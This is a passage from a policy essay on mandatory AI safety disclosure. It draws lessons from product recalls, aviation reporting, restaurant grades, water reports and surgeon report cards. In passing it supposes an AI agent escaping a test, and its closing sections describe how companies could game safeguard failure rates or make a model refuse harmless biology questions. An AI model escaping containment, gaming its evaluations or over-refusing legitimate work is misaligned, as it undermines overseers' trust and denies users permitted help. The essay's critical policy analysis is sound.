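- On 12 April Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

*New Recall of Dangerous Infant Sleepers is Important, But Process Flawed* reports that Kids II, another manufacturer, recalled its sleepers later that month, after Consumer Reports had linked them to four deaths.

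The CPSC had information about these deaths while parents were still buying the product. The timing strongly suggests that the accidental release led to the recall, though the CPSC might have acted later anyway. By the time it repeated the recall announcements, the CPSC had received reports of twelve more deaths, eight of them in Rock 'n Plays, according to Consumer Reports' *Fisher-Price and Kids2 have failed to get dangerous sleepers out*.

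The accident could also have helped test whether publicity makes companies report less. If it does, some of the 11,000 exposed firms should have sent the CPSC fewer or vaguer reports after April 2019. None of the published accounts of the episode compares reports from before and after. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies had also just seen what could happen to a manufacturer with an undisclosed hazard.

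### A pilot's near miss and a company's dead customer

A pilot who almost hits a mountain may be one of very few people who know about it. NASA can remove the names of the pilot and the airline and still warn every crew that uses the same approach. For parents, however, the product's name was the most useful fact in the file, and the May 2018 alert was of little help because it left the name out.

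The aviation evidence mostly concerns individuals who admit to mistakes that did no harm. Companies' reports of deaths and injuries also depend less on goodwill, because the law punishes companies that don't file them and the victim's family or the police usually know that something has happened. Confidentiality may still make a company's account a little franker, but the experience with cars and sleepers gives little reason to think that this gain justifies withholding the information from customers.

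An AI version of NASA's programme could therefore take reports from engineers and outside testers. It would have to protect them from dismissal, which an AI researcher is more likely to fear than a regulator's fine. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a government office receiving AI reports couldn't stop an employer from dismissing someone unless the law gave it that power. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots may fly the same route, but only a handful of people may have worked on a particular training run, so their managers could easily guess who had reported a problem with it.

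Some near misses are known only to the company, such as when an agent escapes from a test and harms nobody. The FAA's programme for airlines that disclose their own violations seems a better model for these. An AI company could avoid a fine if it reported the escape before anyone else discovered it, and if it fixed the cause. The regulator could publish an anonymous account. If the agent had broken into somebody else's system, the company would also have to tell the victim.

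### Companies that refuse to sign

Carmakers and toymakers can't opt out of their reporting duties, but an AI company can refuse to sign a code. Drafters therefore have to worry that strict publication rules will drive companies away as well as make their reports less frank.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the EU's general-purpose AI code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). City AM's *Zuckerberg's open source gamble collides with EU regulation* reports that he also said Meta shared other businesses' fear that the EU's overreach would hold back advanced AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on it.

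Kaplan didn't mention confidentiality or public summaries in these statements. The duty to publish summaries may have been one of the measures he had in mind, since the Act itself doesn't require companies to publish safety frameworks. But Meta later let METR examine its most capable internal models, so its refusal to sign didn't mean it rejected all outside scrutiny.

xAI's decision fits the theory even less well. On 31 July 2025 it said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It explained that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were an overreach. The chapter it accepted is the one that requires public summaries, whereas the transparency chapter, which it rejected, only encourages publication. xAI does resist some kinds of publication, as its lawsuit over California's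 training-data law shows, but it evidently didn't regard the safety summaries as a reason to stay out. The duty may simply have been too weak to worry about.

Two companies' public statements are weak evidence, since a company may not give its real reasons. But they suggest that copyright, legal uncertainty and the cost of compliance matter at least as much as publicity.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still subject to the AI Act, and EU officials have said that it may face closer scrutiny, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025). But it is not bound by the promise to publish summaries, which appears only in the code.

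Companies' threats to leave a code are therefore more credible in response to demands that they publish more information than to demands that they give more to the AI Office. The EU could remove this leverage by putting a minimum publication duty in the AI Act itself, much as California did with SB 53.

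## Whether publication changes what companies do

A publication duty in the AI Act would make people safer only if companies behaved differently because of what they had to publish. AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured this well. Economists have measured the effects of similar duties on restaurants, water suppliers and heart surgeons, and their results differ widely from one another.

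### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but restaurants hadn't had to show customers the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie) compared 13,544 restaurants before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards in 1998. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not previously depended on its hygiene score, but after the change an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

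The fall in illness mattered most, because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie took it as evidence that kitchens really were cleaner, and many officials were persuaded. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and people cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates identified by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

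Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding. While designing a trial of restaurant grades for the Seattle area, they noticed that hospital admissions varied too erratically to be a useful measure, so they extended the Los Angeles record from 5 years to 26. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling.

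The original study used a second group of illnesses as a check. In outline, the calculation was:

effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − the same change in the rest of California) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change in the rest of California)

The second bracket should remove anything that affected digestive admissions in general. But Ho and colleagues point out that the statistical model left out a term, and so assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when they actually moved in opposite directions. When Ho and colleagues added the missing term and also counted campylobacter, another common food infection, the estimated fall in admissions shrank from about 26% to about 10%, which could be due to chance. The original method also produced a similar "benefit" in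 nearby counties that never changed their grading.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a clear decline compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have had an effect beyond the county. Such an effect is possible, but it can't explain a fall that began almost four years before the grades.

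Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the scores or revenue, so diners probably did respond to the cards. But without the illness result, it is again unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors.

### Water suppliers' reports to customers

The evidence on drinking water is stronger. A 1996 law required American water suppliers to write an annual report for customers listing every violation of water standards. Suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so the main change was that customers would hear about them too. Water is therefore a better test than restaurants of whether publication adds anything to reporting to a regulator.

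The law required more of larger suppliers. Those serving up to 500 people only had to provide the report on request. Those serving more than 500 had to make it public, for example in a local newspaper. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to customers, and those serving at least 100,000 also had to put it online.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) looked at 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The large ones had broken a rule about once every two years. Bennear and Olmstead write in their summary of the research, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, that mailing the reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

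A national follow-up of more than 46,000 suppliers found a similar result. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched suppliers that had to publish their reports with similar ones that didn't. Disclosure reduced health violations by about a third, and the effect lasted at least four years. Mailing the report or putting it online had little further effect that they could measure reliably. The smallest suppliers still had to give the report to anyone who asked, so the reduction is some evidence that publishing by default does more than a right to request.

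It is less clear why the suppliers improved. Customers could hardly switch suppliers, because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. Some may have bought bottled water instead, but drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use. Bennear and Olmstead first thought that suppliers feared political pressure. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, since the violations were already in the suppliers' records.

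In the national data, suppliers responded about equally whatever their customers' income or politics, which Baker and colleagues think makes political pressure an unlikely cause. They now favour the explanation that measuring and reporting led suppliers to improve their own processes, though they had no data on those processes. If they are right, an AI company might benefit from having to write an honest report even if few people read it. But the suppliers had been reporting to the state for years before the improvement, so the prospect of outside readers may still have made managers pay attention.

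Some suppliers also improved their reported results without improving the water. *Sampling out* examined monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts systems and found that some took extra samples to avoid violating the rule on coliform bacteria. For larger systems, the rule allowed no more than 5% of samples to test positive in a month. A supplier with 3 positives in 50 samples was over the limit, at 6%, but 20 more clean samples would lower the share to 4.3%. *Sampling out* found that many more violations would have occurred without the extra samples.

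Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this nationally, because they would have needed paper records from every supplier. Some of the national improvement therefore might not be real. They did test for another trick, in which suppliers use more disinfectant to kill bacteria but leave more harmful by-products in the water, and found no sign of it.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons examining a patient could see risks the data didn't capture, so they could lower their rates by turning away people who seemed likely to die.

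Earlier studies had reported large improvements in New York, but they mostly followed patients who had the operation, so they would have missed anyone surgeons had turned away. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following elderly people admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so a hospital can't easily choose whom to admit. The study compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

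Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a group did not become healthier. The number of operations rose, and all of the increase was among healthier patients.

Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by roughly half a point from 5.5%. Deaths in this group also increased in one version of the analysis, but not in the other. Hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by about 4%.

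The one clear benefit of publication was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. In a separate survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

### What has to happen for disclosure to work

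In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) try to explain why some disclosure laws work and others don't. They describe a chain of events in which a company publishes information, people understand it and make different choices, and the company notices and changes its behaviour. The law succeeds only if that change serves the law's purpose. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have affected behaviour without reducing heart disease.

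People use new information if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when they are making a decision, and is easy to understand. A grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. Safety sheets on workplace chemicals do much worse. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of their contents, and many couldn't easily change jobs anyway. A law requiring 60 days' notice of factory closures produces a simple message, but the notice usually comes too late for anyone to change the decision to close.

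Companies must also have a reason to respond. American banks have to publish data on their mortgage lending by race, sex and income. Few borrowers look at these data, but community groups used them to find evidence of discrimination. Banks responded most when they wanted to merge, because regulators then examined their lending. AI companies might similarly pay more attention to critics when bidding for a government contract.

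Fung and colleagues rated eight policies, and only company accounts and restaurant grades scored highly with both readers and the organisations that had to disclose. Restaurant grades look like a weaker example since the reanalysis, because there is no longer good evidence that illnesses fell.

Some companies act before anyone complains. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites, among other examples, chemical companies that cut toxic pollution before the public or press had responded to the figures. *Full Disclosure* notes that some executives said they looked at the total for the first time because they had to sign the pollution reports. An AI law could require a chief executive to sign the model report, which would cost very little.

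### The case against mandatory disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that disclosure laws almost always fail. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and ordinary people have to read it, understand it and use it well. They argue that failure at any stage is enough to make the law useless. Their evidence includes studies of loan terms, consent forms for surgery and online contracts. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

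According to a review of their book by Bubb, another law professor, they argue in part that most people dislike making decisions and don't want to study every important choice carefully. They also worry that disclosure drives out better regulation. A legislature that has passed a publication law can feel that it has dealt with the problem, and companies may prefer such a law to one that restricts what they sell.

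The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notice meant to help an inexperienced person make a complicated choice, but they don't claim that information never helps.

Most chatbot users probably won't read a long safety report. But in the water results, suppliers improved even though their customers had almost no choice. Disclosure can apparently work through the company that writes the document, or through a few expert readers, without changing what ordinary customers do.

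### Who could act on an AI safety summary

Several groups have more time and expertise than an ordinary user, and some have power over AI companies. Each would need something different from a public summary.

| Reader | Possible response | What the reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Choose another supplier | Results on risks to their own business, before they sign |
| Insurers | Raise the price of cover, or refuse it | Failure rates and incident counts that help predict losses |
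| Investors | Sell, or put pressure on the board | Signs of coming fines, lawsuits or lost sales |
| Courts | Penalise false or broken promises | Precise wording, and proof of what the company did |
| Journalists | Explain the document and expose contradictions | Enough detail to check one claim against another |
| Staff | Report that the document is wrong | Protection from dismissal |

Business customers have the most direct influence on an AI company's revenue, but their interests only partly match the public's. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant is protecting their own health. A bank choosing an AI model likewise cares whether it will leak account details, but a small chance that the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon barely affects the bank's costs. Customers may therefore reward companies for reliability and privacy while largely ignoring the severe risks that the codes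 are meant to reduce. Insurers and investors also largely overlook these risks unless the company would have to pay for the harm.

Timing also matters. California requires a summary by release day, so a careful buyer can read it before choosing a model. Under the EU code, the summary could come out after a customer has built its product around the model.

In 2026, the readers who visibly acted on OpenAI's safety documents were a watchdog, journalists and state lawyers. They did so in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and in California's lawsuit, neither of which began with a business customer, an insurer or an investor.

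It is also hard to find a safety improvement in this record that came from someone reading a document. OpenAI paused a training run and began a new framework in August, but much more likely because of the attack on Hugging Face than because of the Midas Project's complaint six months earlier. California's lawsuit could still make other companies more careful about what they promise, or about keeping their promises.

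### Comparing one company with another

In all three measured cases, a public body decided what to measure. County inspectors graded the restaurants, federal rules set the limits for water, and state officials calculated the surgeons' death rates. AI companies mostly set and score their own tests, so readers have much less reason to think a better result means a safer model.

Weil and colleagues advise governments to consider alternatives to disclosure when there is no agreed way to measure a risk, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when officials lack the capacity to oversee it. All three conditions hold at least partly for severe AI risks. Rules that require particular safeguards, or that forbid a release until an outsider has tested the model, may then protect people better than more reporting.

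Letter grades for AI models would probably be premature. Fung and colleagues warn that simple ratings can confuse people when knowledge is changing quickly or experts disagree. They think detailed data are more useful in such cases, because specialists can interpret them for everyone else. This suggests writing summaries about AI models mainly for researchers, journalists and professional buyers, and attaching the underlying figures.

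Readers can already compare some facts across companies. Any company can state whether outsiders tested the final model, how many days they had, whether they saw the version with the fewest safeguards, and whether the company delayed the launch because of what the testers found. These answers don't measure danger, but a reader can compare them without knowing how each company defines "high" risk.

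### A better document without a safer model

An AI company could copy the water suppliers' trick. Suppose its safeguard fails to block 12 of 100 dangerous requests. The company then adds 200 easier requests to the test, and the safeguard misses 2 of them. The published failure rate falls from 12% to 4.7% (14 of 300), although the safeguard hasn't changed and an attacker can still use the original 12 requests.

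AI companies could also respond as the surgeons did. A company could stop running the tests on which its models do badly, or test a version very different from the one its own staff use. It could also make the model refuse far more questions about biology. That would improve its score on dangerous requests, but students and doctors with harmless questions would lose out, much as the sicker heart patients did. A company that wanted good grades from outsiders could look for a lenient evaluator.

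A company may add tests to cover a new danger, so extra tests are not always a trick. *Beyond Violations*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, finds a similar ambiguity in water testing. Suppliers that take more samples than required report fewer violations, but official records alone can't show why. An AI company could remove much of the doubt by publishing results for old and new tests separately and reporting how many harmless requests the model refused. The regulator or an outside evaluator could also keep a set of test questions secret and run the same set on every company's model.
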